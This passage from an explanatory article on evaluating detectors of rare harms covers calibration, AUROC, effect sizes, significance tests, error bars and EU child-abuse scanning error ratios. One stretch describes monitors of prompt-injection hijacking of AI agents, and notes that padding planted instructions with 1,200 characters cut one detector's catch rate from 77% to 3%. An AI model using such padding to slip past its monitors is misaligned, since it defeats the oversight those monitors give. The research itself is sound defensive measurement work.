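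The same correction works for other scores. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of ways to control language models, uses a calibrated F1 so that the score doesn't depend on how common each class is in the data. In medical imaging, *ESR Essentials* advises researchers to check whether a disease is as common in the study as in the population where doctors will use the tool.

Calibration can't make up for a small test, though. If a detector raises ten false alarms on 1,000 harmless items, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the running example's precision could then be between about 5% and 16%.

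### A high AUROC with mostly false alarms

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

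AUROC compares one harmful item with one harmless item at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many of each the test contains. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* found that it stayed mostly flat as the share of positives changed, with small fluctuations when positives were extremely rare. Siblini and colleagues object that AUROC gives false positives too little weight. It covers every threshold, including many that would flag far too much harmless traffic to be usable.

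An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions planted by an attacker and follow them. Some detectors look for signs of this hijacking in the record of the tools the agent used. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of each evaluation's test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The audit wasn't a systematic review and may have missed relevant work.

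The three researchers then ran their own tests on synthetic sessions from the AgentDrift benchmark and recorded runs of real models from the AgentDojo benchmark. They trained some detectors themselves and fixed those detectors' thresholds without looking at the test data. They calculated precision for an attack rate of 2%. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a tool released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. They ran it with two models and used its own rule for raising an alert.

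| Detector | Benchmark | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | AgentDrift | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | AgentDrift | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90% | 17% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |

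The logistic regression, which uses tool counts and simple features such as session length, raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one at that attack rate. On the test set, where half the sessions were attacks, its precision was about 80%.

The two versions of AlignmentCheck have almost the same AUROC, but their precision differs by a factor of three. The 32% has a wide interval, from 20% to 59%, partly because AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions.

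### When the cases themselves change

Calibration assumes that the detector's two error rates will be the same in real traffic as on the test. That was a good assumption for the toxic comments in an earlier section, where both tests drew their harmless comments from the same source. It fails if the harmful or harmless items in real traffic are of a different kind from those on the test.

Abbasi and colleagues measured this on AgentDrift, which includes harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of the hard ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. The 7.6% in the table is for a mix in which 27% of harmless sessions are hard. Going from all ordinary to all hard sessions lowers precision as much as a drop in the attack rate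 from about 3.2% to 1%.

An operator who knows the mix of harmless cases in its traffic can still correct for it if the publisher gives a separate false positive rate for each kind. The overall false positive rate is then the average of those rates, weighted by how common each kind is in that traffic. Abbasi and colleagues recommend publishing these separate rates. The correction can't account for kinds of harmless cases that the test left out, because their rates were never measured.

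*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how large that gap can be. Fomin combined 18 data sets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples, and trained classifiers on a language model's internal signals as it read them. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test examples came from the same data sets as the training examples, but 0.912 when the classifiers were trained on all the data sets except one and tested on the one left out. With three other language models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

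The false positive rate varied even more between sources. On five data sets that contained only harmless text, it ranged from 0.4% for a collection of general questions and requests to 17.4% for emails from the energy company Enron. At a base rate of 0.1%, those rates would produce about 400 and 17,400 false alarms per 100,000 items. When the training data included other Enron emails, the rate on Enron emails was 0.8%, although Fomin measured that on a different sample.

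A likely reason for the gap is that data sets have recognisable styles. Six of Fomin's data sets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could label an example correctly just by recognising which data set it came from. A separate classifier that he trained to identify the data set was right up to 96.6% of the time. But removing the features he had identified as shortcuts barely changed the results, so he doesn't claim that they caused the gap. Seven standard remedies failed to close it.

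Abbasi and colleagues found a more extreme case. A detector that read the full text of each AgentDrift session had an AUROC of 0.999 and no false alarms on the test. Its precision, as estimated from calibration, would have been at least 77% at a 2% attack rate. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.520, little better than chance, and it flagged nothing at its original threshold.

The detector had apparently learned how AgentDrift's makers generated their data. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but in under 5% of the attacked ones. AgentDojo has similar clues. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of its hijacked sessions and none of the harmless ones. The two benchmarks differ in so many ways that the researchers can't say which difference caused the failure. AlignmentCheck, which they trained on neither benchmark, ranked AgentDojo sessions well, but the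 version using Claude flagged 31% of AgentDrift's harmless sessions, compared with 3.8% of AgentDojo's.

New tools can have a similar effect. When the researchers hid all the tool names, the neural network's false positive rate on AgentDrift rose from 4.5% to 74%, and the network, which had ranked sessions better than the logistic regression, now ranked them worse. Training the network with some tool names hidden largely prevented this.

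Attackers can also change the cases on purpose. Adding 1,200 characters to the text containing the planted instructions cut the logistic regression's detection rate from 77% to 3%, because the model had learned to associate short text with attacks. The researchers didn't test whether the longer text would still have hijacked an agent.

It is hard to know in advance whether a test will make a detector look too good or too bad. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for screening prompts, warns that many synthetic safety data sets contain too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A detector tested on them will seem to raise fewer false alarms than it really does. Evidence from medicine suggests the opposite can happen. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that a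 test's error rates changed with how common the disease was. In the pooled results, false positive rates tended to be lower where the disease was rarer. A detector tested mostly on borderline prompts might likewise raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, most of which looks nothing like misuse.

Companies can check the false positive rate by running the detector on a sample of their own traffic before anyone acts on its flags, since the share of items it flags limits how high that rate can be. Checking the true positive rate is much harder, because it requires a representative set of harmful items from the same traffic, including ones the detector missed.

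## What effect sizes and randomisation tests add

Shepperd and MacDonell intended Standardised Accuracy (SA) to be reported with Glass's Δ and a randomisation test. Glass's Δ is meant to show whether an improvement on guessing is large enough to matter, and the randomisation test whether chance could explain it. For rare harms, though, both are misleading, and other statistical tools serve these purposes better.

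### Two readings of Δ

Δ is the guesser's average error minus the detector's, divided by the standard deviation of guessing. With yes-or-no labels, each guess is wrong with probability g = 2π(1 − π), so the errors on individual items have a standard deviation of √(g(1 − g)). A perfect detector makes no errors, which gives the highest Δ that any detector can reach:

largest Δ = g ÷ √(g(1 − g)) = √(g ÷ (1 − g))

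At a base rate of 0.1%, g is about 0.002 and the largest possible Δ is about 0.045. Cohen called an effect of 0.2 "small", so even a detector that caught every harmful item with no false alarms would fall well short of a small effect. A perfect detector falls short whenever fewer than about 2% of items are harmful. No detector can reach a "large" effect of 0.8 unless harmful items make up at least 27% of the test.

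This reading uses the spread of single guesses, as Shepperd and MacDonell did in their worked figures. Azzeh and colleagues seem to have used the spread of whole guessing runs. On the same 77 Desharnais projects, they report an SA of 46% for a form of estimation by analogy, almost the same as the 45.4% from 2012, but a Δ of 4.79 compared with 0.446. Their Δ is larger because good and bad guesses largely cancel out within a run, which leaves a much smaller spread to divide by.

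For a detector tested on n items, the number of errors in a guessing run has a standard deviation of √(nπ(1 − π)). When harm is rare, Δ is therefore about twice the square root of the number of harmful items for a perfect detector, and about the square root of that number for a detector that never flags anything. The table uses a base rate of 0.1%.

| | Δ, spread of single guesses | Δ, spread of runs, 1,000 items | Δ, spread of runs, 100,000 items |
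|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 0.045 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Never-flag detector | 0.022 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Running example | −0.18 | −8.1 | −81 |

On the second reading, the never-flag detector gets a "large" effect even when the test set has only one harmful item. A bigger test set inflates Δ further even if the detector stays the same. This happens in Azzeh and colleagues' own results, where one method had an SA of 70% and a Δ of 4.04 on 18 projects, but an SA of 67% and a Δ of 12.78 on 499 projects.

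Δ is then also no longer a separate check, because, like the randomisation test, it measures how many standard deviations a result lies from the average guessing run. One result had a Δ of 0.72, above Azzeh and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, but its SA was only 10% and guessing would do as well about a quarter of the time.

Values of Δ from the two readings can't be compared. *Are Comprehensive Quality Models Necessary for Evaluating Software Quality?* reports an effect size (Δ) of 0.70 for a model with an SA of 61%, tested on almost 2,000 programs. If Δ were calculated using the spread of runs, the same result would give a value of about 42.

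*Agile Effort Estimation* keeps SA but replaces Δ with the Vargha–Delaney statistic, Â₁₂. This is the chance that a random error from one method is larger than a random error from another, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no labels, it is

Â₁₂ = ½ + (guesser's error rate − detector's error rate) ÷ 2

When harm is rare, the guesser and the detector are both usually right, so nearly every comparison between them is a tie. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and even a perfect detector scores only 0.501 at a base rate of 0.1%. This effect size is much more useful for comparing a detector's scores on harmful and harmless items, where it equals AUROC.

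### Passing the test by never flagging

In Shepperd and MacDonell's randomisation test, a predictor must have a lower error than the 5% quantile of guessing, which only one guessing run in twenty beats. Over 100,000 items at a base rate of 0.1%, guessing produces about 200 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the 5% quantile is about 183 errors.

The never-flag detector makes 100 errors and passes by a wide margin, while the running example makes 1,009 and fails by a wider one. The result is also backwards for Finley's forecasts. The threshold for the occasions he forecast is about 88 errors, so Finley fails with 95, while Gilbert's constant forecast passes with 51.

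This doesn't require a large test set. If the set contains three harmful items among thousands, the guesser will flag about three items on average and will flag none only about 5% of the time, so a detector that never flags anything will already appear skilled.

Shepperd and MacDonell also wanted an effect size, partly because very small differences can be statistically significant in a large sample. Here the never-flag detector makes half as many errors as the guesser, which isn't a small difference.

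### Shuffling the labels

A different randomisation test fixes this by keeping the detector's flags fixed and shuffling the true labels, so that a random 100 of the 100,000 items count as harmful. The researcher counts how many of those 100 the detector flagged, repeats the shuffle many times, and checks how often the count is at least as high as the number of harmful items the detector really caught. Fisher's exact test calculates the same probability without shuffling.

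The detector in the running example flags 1,089 items, 90 of which are harmful. If the harm labels are shuffled at random, about one flagged item is harmful on average, with a standard deviation of about one, so luck can't explain the detector's result. The never-flag detector catches nothing in any shuffle, so every shuffle matches its real result and the p-value is 1. The p-value is also 1 for a detector that flags everything.

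The randomisation test gives the same p-value whether it uses accuracy, J, kappa or the Matthews coefficient. It holds the number of flags and the number of harmful items fixed, so the number of harmful items caught determines the whole confusion matrix, and all four scores rise with each extra catch.

The next table shows the results of the two tests for three detectors. The third is a hypothetical weak detector that flags as many items as the running example but catches only four of the 100 harmful ones.

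| | Catches | Errors | Beats the 5% quantile of guessing? | Beats shuffled labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-flag detector | 0 | 100 | Yes | No (p = 1) |
| Running example | 90 | 1,009 | No | Yes |
| Weak detector | 4 | 1,181 | No | Yes (p = 0.02) |

The weak detector passes the randomisation test because random flags would catch four or more harmful items only about 2% of the time. Yet its precision is under 0.4%, and it misses 96% of the harmful items. The running example also passes, with a precision of 8.3%. A pass therefore shows only that the flags have some connection with harm, which is a very low standard for a product.

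A few AI researchers already publish a baseline of this kind. Abbasi and colleagues include a row for 2,000 random scorers in their table of detectors for hijacked AI agents. The random scorers' average precision, which combines precision across thresholds, ranged from 0.019 to 0.027 at a 2% attack rate. Every real detector scored above that range, including the Claude-based version of AlignmentCheck, which scored 0.072. Yet about 95 of every 100 alerts from that version would be false on the same data.

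### Comparing two detectors

Significance tests are more useful for deciding whether a new detector really differs from an old one. If both have labelled the same items, McNemar's test ignores every item on which both were right or both were wrong. Let b be the number of items that only the first detector got wrong, and c the number that only the second did. If the detectors are equally good, b and c should differ only by luck, and the test statistic is

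(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the test to compare detectors of AI-written peer reviews. When the detectors disagree on fewer than 25 items, it uses an exact version, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one between b and c.

On a whole test set, McNemar's test compares accuracy, so it counts a miss and a false alarm equally. For rare harms it is better to run it twice, once on the harmful items and once on the harmless ones. Of the two Meta judges from an earlier section, judge A caught 63 of the 83 violations and judge B caught 47. The published counts don't show how many violations both judges caught. With the least possible overlap, A alone would have caught 36 and B alone 20, which gives a p-value just under 0.05, and more overlap would make it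 smaller.

Judge A also raised 133 false alarms to B's 69, a difference far too large to be due to chance, however many of those false alarms the two judges shared. Both differences are probably real, but choosing between the judges still requires deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

A paired permutation test can compare detectors on scores that McNemar's test can't, such as precision or kappa. The researcher swaps the two detectors' labels on about half the items, chosen at random, recalculates the difference between their scores, and repeats this thousands of times. If few of these differences are as large as the real one, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

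Testing both systems on the same items also reduces the number of items needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. Accounting for the pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with the usual 80% reliability.

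The shortage is worse for detectors of rare harms. Suppose a company wants to know whether an update has raised the true positive rate from 90% to 92%. The new version catches 4% of harmful items that the old one missed, and misses 2% that the old one caught. The company would need about 1,170 harmful items for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, according to the formula that Kotawala uses. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample would need more than a million items to include that many harmful ones.

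When a paper compares many detectors, some differences will look significant by chance. Abbasi and colleagues therefore use the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### Error bars depend on the harmful cases

If the running example's figures came from a test on 100,000 items, its accuracy of 98.99% would have a margin of error of only 0.06 percentage points. But the true positive rate would be based on 100 harmful items, so its 95% interval would run from about 83% to 94%. If the test had 10,000 items, ten of them harmful, and the detector caught nine, that interval would run from 60% to 98%. Adding more harmless items narrows the margin of error on accuracy without improving the estimate of how much harmful content the detector misses.

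These intervals use Wilson's method, one of two that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. The usual method takes the square root of rate × (1 − rate) ÷ N as the standard error, then adds about twice that amount to the rate and subtracts it to get the interval. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. When the rate is exactly 0% or 100%, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the result were certain.

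In simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. Wilson's method and a simple Bayesian method were reliable at every test size. The paper's title advises against the usual method for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". A true positive rate is calculated only from the harmful items, so even a test on 100,000 items can be too small for the usual method if few of them are harmful.

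Bowyer and colleagues also cover scores such as F1 and the Matthews coefficient, which are not simple averages. They draw thousands of plausible confusion matrices from a Bayesian model, calculate the score for each, and take the middle 95% of the results. Their default model in effect adds one imaginary item to each of the four cells. This has little effect with 100 harmful items, but with only three, a detector that caught them all would have an estimated true positive rate of 80%.

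All these methods need adjusting when items come in groups, such as several messages from one user. Kotawala found that four of nine gaps between neighbouring models on a second leaderboard were too small to resolve. The number rose to six after allowing for questions that shared a subject. Abbasi and colleagues resample whole groups of related sessions for the same reason. They also found that discarding attacks to imitate a 2% attack rate made one interval about 2.5 times as wide as keeping them all and recalculating for that rate.

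A 2026 draft from the US standards institute NIST also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors for AI test scores, according to ExecutiveGov. Another NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population needs a wider interval, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on that population. A detector's publisher should use the wider interval, since operators care about future traffic rather than the test prompts.

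Neither distinction helps much if evaluation guidance doesn't cover detectors. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to check that they have enough test items. But it mostly concerns what models can do, and it excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results.

### What zero errors prove

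The error bar that disappears at 0% matters most for false alarms, because publishers like to report that there were none. If a detector's true false positive rate is q, the chance of no false alarms on n harmless items is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation is called the rule of three. As *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts, Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

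Anthropic took its nuclear classifier's zero false positives as a sign that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But the test had only about 80 harmless prompts, so the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/80), or about 3.7%. At a base rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate that high would mean about 3,670 false alarms for every 95 catches. The test result is therefore compatible with a precision anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The detection rate of 94.8% is much better established, with a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 97%, because about 220 of the prompts were harmful.

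*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists how many clean trials various bounds require. The table adds a fourth row to that list and gives the lowest precision each bound allows for a detector that catches 90% of harmful items at a base rate of 0.1%.

| Harmless items without a false alarm | Upper bound on the false positive rate | Lowest precision at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
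| 29 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 299 | 1% | 8.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 90% |

A publisher could produce nearly 30,000 harmless prompts fairly easily. But the trials must also be independent and come from the conditions in which the detector will operate, which is harder to achieve. Artificial prompts like the nuclear classifier's don't meet this requirement.

Such bounds take very little space to report. Abbasi and colleagues tested one detector that raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, and their table gives "≤ 0.004" beside the zero.

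Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean test result by how far it should shift someone's beliefs. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 test prompts, the odds that its true rate of harmful outputs is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of almost 14, but the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

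The same method works for false alarms. A buyer might want to know whether the nuclear classifier's false positive rate is 1%, as in the running example, or 0.1%. Getting no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts is about twice as likely at the lower rate, so a buyer who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one about a one-in-three chance.

### Effect sizes for rare harms

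Since Δ fails for rare harms, a publisher needs another way to express how strong a detector is. The ratio TPR ÷ FPR, which an earlier section used to rank detectors by precision, is known as the likelihood ratio of a flag. A second ratio, (1 − TPR) ÷ (1 − FPR), shows how much a pass changes the odds that an item is harmful. Guessing gives 1 on both, whatever the base rate. The odds ratio combines them by dividing the first by the second, which is the same as

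odds ratio = (TP × TN) ÷ (FP × FN)

The table compares the running example with the detector from the previous section that has the same J but flags more items (99% of harmful ones and 10% of harmless ones).

| | Running example | Eager detector |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 90 | 9.9 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Odds ratio | 891 | 891 |
| Precision at a base rate of 0.1% | 8.3% | 1.0% |

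The odds ratio is identical for two detectors that would need very different numbers of reviewers. Epidemiologists often use it because it doesn't change with the proportions of cases and non-cases in a study, but both likelihood ratios share that advantage and also distinguish between the two kinds of error. A flag from the detector in the running example is much stronger evidence of harm than a flag from the eager detector, whose passes are much stronger evidence of safety.

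A likelihood ratio also needs an interval, and its width usually depends on the number of false alarms. If a publisher tests the running example on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items and sees ten false alarms, the estimated ratio is 90, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 167. With no false alarms, the estimate is infinite, so the publisher should report a lower limit instead. For the nuclear classifier, that limit is about 26.

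The easiest effect size to understand when comparing two products is the difference in true positive rate at the same false positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues' audit of eleven evaluations lists one evaluation, of Meta's LlamaFirewall, that reports detection at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. If an old and a new detector both have a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the old one catches 45% of a set of 500 harmful items while the new one catches 60% of the same set, the new detector catches 15 more per 100 harmful items with no extra false alarms.

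If the new detector alone catches 100 of those items and the old one alone catches 25, the margin of error on the 15 points is about four points either way. Ignoring the pairing would give a margin of about six. Both margins assume that the thresholds give a false positive rate of 0.1%, and establishing that takes many harmless items. With only 1,000, a rate of 0.1% means a single false alarm, so one unusual item could determine the threshold.

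## What can be measured when only flagged items are checked

All the scores compared so far need the four counts of the confusion matrix. A test set supplies them because someone has labelled every item. On live traffic, reviewers usually open only the items a detector flags, so they learn how many flags were right but not how many harmful items the detector missed.

Suppose reviewers check all 1,089 flags that the detector in the running example raises on 100,000 items, and confirm 90. The 98,911 items it didn't flag contain an unknown number of misses. The table gives the scores for three possible numbers of misses.

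| Harmful items missed | TPR | Accuracy | J | Kappa | MCC | SA | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98.99% | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.27 | −405% | 8.3% |
| 90 | 50% | 98.91% | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.20 | −203% | 8.3% |
| 910 | 9% | 98.09% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 4% | 8.3% |

The reviewers would see the same 90 catches and 999 false alarms in every row. J ranges from excellent to almost worthless, while kappa hardly changes between the first two rows. Standardised Accuracy (SA) improves as the detector misses more, because the random guesser's errors rise faster than the detector's. With 910 misses there are 1,000 harmful items, and the random guesser's errors rise from about 200 to 1,980.

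Some questions can be answered without knowing the number of misses. A detector beats the never-flag detector on accuracy exactly when its catches outnumber its false alarms, which they don't here. The break-even cost ratio of 11.1 and net benefit also use only those two counts. The false positive rate is nearly certain too, at 1.00% to 1.01% across the three rows, because almost all the passed items are harmless in every row.

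Reviewers can also compare two detectors by checking every item that either one flags. The keyword filter from an earlier section caught 40 harmful items, and the running example caught 90. Both ran on the same items, so the running example's true positive rate is 2.25 times the filter's, however many harmful items both missed.

### Five companies and their error ratios

In 2021 the EU gave messaging and webmail services a temporary exemption from its privacy rules so they could scan for child sexual abuse. In return, they had to publish the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" of their tools. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects the figures five companies submitted for 2023 and 2024.

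| Company | Error ratio, 2023 | Error ratio, 2024 | What the company divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags that reviewers did not confirm ÷ all flags |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored ÷ items acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action ÷ flagged cases |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Actions reversed ÷ appeals |
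| Microsoft | none | none | Too little data to calculate a ratio |

Google's ratio is one minus precision, so about 99% of its flags were right. The ratio covers only matches with the digital fingerprints of known images, although Google also used a classifier to look for new images. Yubo, a social app for young people, used a similar formula, but its ratio covers only new images and grooming, which are harder to detect. Its higher ratio is therefore not evidence that its tools are worse than Google's.

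Meta's published ratio of 0.32% depends on how often users appeal. In 2023 they appealed against about 254,500 of Meta's 3.6 million actions, or 7%, and Meta restored 4.6% of the appealed items. The ratio is the product of these two percentages, so it counts every action that nobody challenged as correct. If the appealed items were typical of the rest, the error rate would be 4.6%, fourteen times as high. The real rate may well be lower than 4.6%, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

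By 2024, the appeal rate had fallen to 5% and the share of appeals that succeeded had fallen to 2.3%. Both changes lowered Meta's ratio, but only the second suggests that its tools or decisions might have improved.

LinkedIn's 0% is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. (Another table in the same document lists one LinkedIn complaint for 2024.) Such a ratio can reveal little, as an earlier period shows. According to the Commission's first report, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)797* (2023), LinkedIn staff reviewed 75 suspicious files in the second half of 2021 and confirmed only 31 as abuse material. The error ratio would have been 59% by Google's method, but LinkedIn's reversal rate for that period was 0% because nobody appealed.

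That first report acknowledged that reversal rates don't necessarily match the statistical definition of false positives. The European Commission nevertheless wrote in 2025 that the error ratios measure only the technology and exclude human review. That claim is hard to reconcile with ratios based on the outcome of appeals.

"Accuracy" is also used for different measures. The 87% accuracy Yubo reported for grooming detection is actually precision, like Microsoft's 88%. The Commission's next sentence cites 92% accuracy for machine-learning methods from a review by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, who meant the share of all predictions that are correct. The Commission also equates 99% precision in Thorn's image classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate, but both figures could be right only if at least 9% of the scanned images were abuse material.

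### What the totals leave out

Microsoft gave no error ratio, but it was one of only two companies to say how much it scanned. It identified about 32,000 abuse items among 11.7 billion in 2023 and 26,000 among 9.6 billion in 2024, or 0.00027% in both years (about one item in 370,000). This share includes only what Microsoft found, so the base rate could be much higher. Only Google and Yubo reported using classifiers for new material, so Microsoft's figure probably leaves out images that no investigator had seen before.

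Changes in the number of detected cases are just as hard to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house to which all five companies send their reports, received about 832,000 EU-related reports from chat, messaging and email services in 2023 and 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes a wider fall in reports partly to end-to-end encryption, which prevents a service from reading its users' messages, and to companies ending detection. Between the same two years, EU-related grooming reports rose from about 32,000 to 106,000. We can't tell from either change whether abuse became more or less common.

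The Commission concluded that reviewers overwhelmingly confirm flagged material. Google's figures support this for known images, but Yubo's support it less well for new images and grooming. The Commission said it could draw no conclusions from the differences in appeals. It also judged the data insufficient to settle whether the exemption was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits for children justified the intrusion on everyone else's privacy. It then added that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". This is weak reassurance because the companies did not report how much their detectors missed, and they calculated false alarms in different ways.

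### A standard form and a new law

The European Commission had already tried to make the figures comparable. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) set out a reporting form that defined the error rate as the number of automatic flags found wrong on human review, divided by all automatic flags. Companies had to report this rate separately for known images, new images and grooming. None of the five companies used the form for their 2024 figures, arguing that it had arrived too late in the reporting period.

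The form's formula is also flawed because it divides the number of rejected flags by all flags raised, including those nobody checked. If a tool raises 1,000 flags and reviewers check 100 of them and reject 10, the formula gives an error rate of 1%, but the rate among checked flags is 10%. The form also records how many flags people reviewed, so readers can correct the figure if the reviewed flags were a random sample.

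For images, a completed form would give the number of catches, false alarms and total images scanned, leaving only the split between misses and correct passes unknown. For grooming, it would give less information, because the form records flags by user account but scanned text in bytes. The section on errors has no question about misses.

The 2021 law's exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament rejected an extension on 26 March, according to Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2026/1881* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation. In July the Parliament backed a narrower version that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to its page *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). National governments accepted this version on 23 July, and CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that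 it will expire on 3 April 2028.

The text published by the Council of the EU keeps the requirement to report false positives and still doesn't mention misses. The Commission has three months to produce a new form and companies have six months to file their first reports, so the reports should arrive by about the end of January 2027. A person must confirm new images and suspected grooming before a company reports them to the police or a child-protection organisation, so companies should have the data to calculate precision for both.

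Negotiations on a permanent law have stalled. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reported in late November that the Parliament wants scanning to be targeted and approved by a judge, which the Commission and the national governments oppose.

### Sampling the items that passed

To estimate the misses, reviewers can label a random sample of the items that the detector passed, then scale up:

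estimated misses = items passed × (harmful items found ÷ items labelled)

In the running example, one passed item in 9,891 is harmful. A sample of 3,000 passed items would contain no harmful ones about three times in four. By the rule of three, a clean sample is compatible with up to 0.1% of passed items being harmful. That would be 99 misses, so the true positive rate could be as low as 48%.

Labelling takes far longer when only one item in 100,000 is harmful. Ten million items then contain 100 harmful ones, and the detector catches 90 and misses 10. To find about ten misses, reviewers would have to label nearly all of the 9.9 million items the detector did not flag. At 30 seconds each, this would take one person 82,500 hours, or about 46 years of full-time work.

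A less ambitious aim is to show that the detector catches at least half of the harm. Reviewers would need to label about 330,000 passed items, which would take 2,750 hours, and find nothing harmful. There is a 28% chance that the sample would contain a real miss, which would make the result inconclusive.

Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily from items that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Each harmful item they find then counts as one divided by its chance of selection. If the 100,000 highest-scoring passed items contain eight of the ten misses, reviewers with time for 100,000 labels could find those eight by labeling all of these items.

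| Passed items | Number | Misses among them | Items labelled | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 8 | 50,000 | 2 |
| All others | 9.8 million | 2 | 50,000 | 196 |

On average, the reviewers would find four misses in the upper group, compared with 0.1 if they spread all 100,000 labels evenly. This gives them a fairly reliable minimum for the number of misses. But finding a single miss in the lower group would add 196 to their estimate of the total, which is actually ten. The estimate would therefore still have a standard deviation of about 20, compared with 31 for the even spread.

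If reviewers found nothing in the lower group, it could still contain as many as 588 misses, which would put the true positive rate at 13%. Reviewers who skipped that group because it yields so little would never discover a kind of harm that the detector scores low, which is the kind it is most likely to miss.

Checking the detector against another source of harmful cases, such as user complaints, takes less work. If users report 50 harmful items and the detector had already flagged 45 of them, its true positive rate on those items is 90%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 96%. That estimate applies to all harmful items only if the reported cases resemble the unreported ones. A child who doesn't recognise grooming won't report it, and two adults exchanging illegal images have no reason to report each other.

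### When the labels are wrong

These calculations assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Collot and colleagues treat human annotators as classifiers with their own error rates, and for rare harms even a small error rate can severely distort the results.

Suppose reviewers label 100,000 items, recognise all 100 harmful ones, and wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. Of their 1,099 "harmful" labels, 999 (91%) are then wrong. The next table shows how three detectors score against these labels, assuming that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the detectors'.

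| | Perfect detector | Running example | Never-flag detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| TPR | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Precision | 100% | 9.2% | undefined |
| J | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0 |
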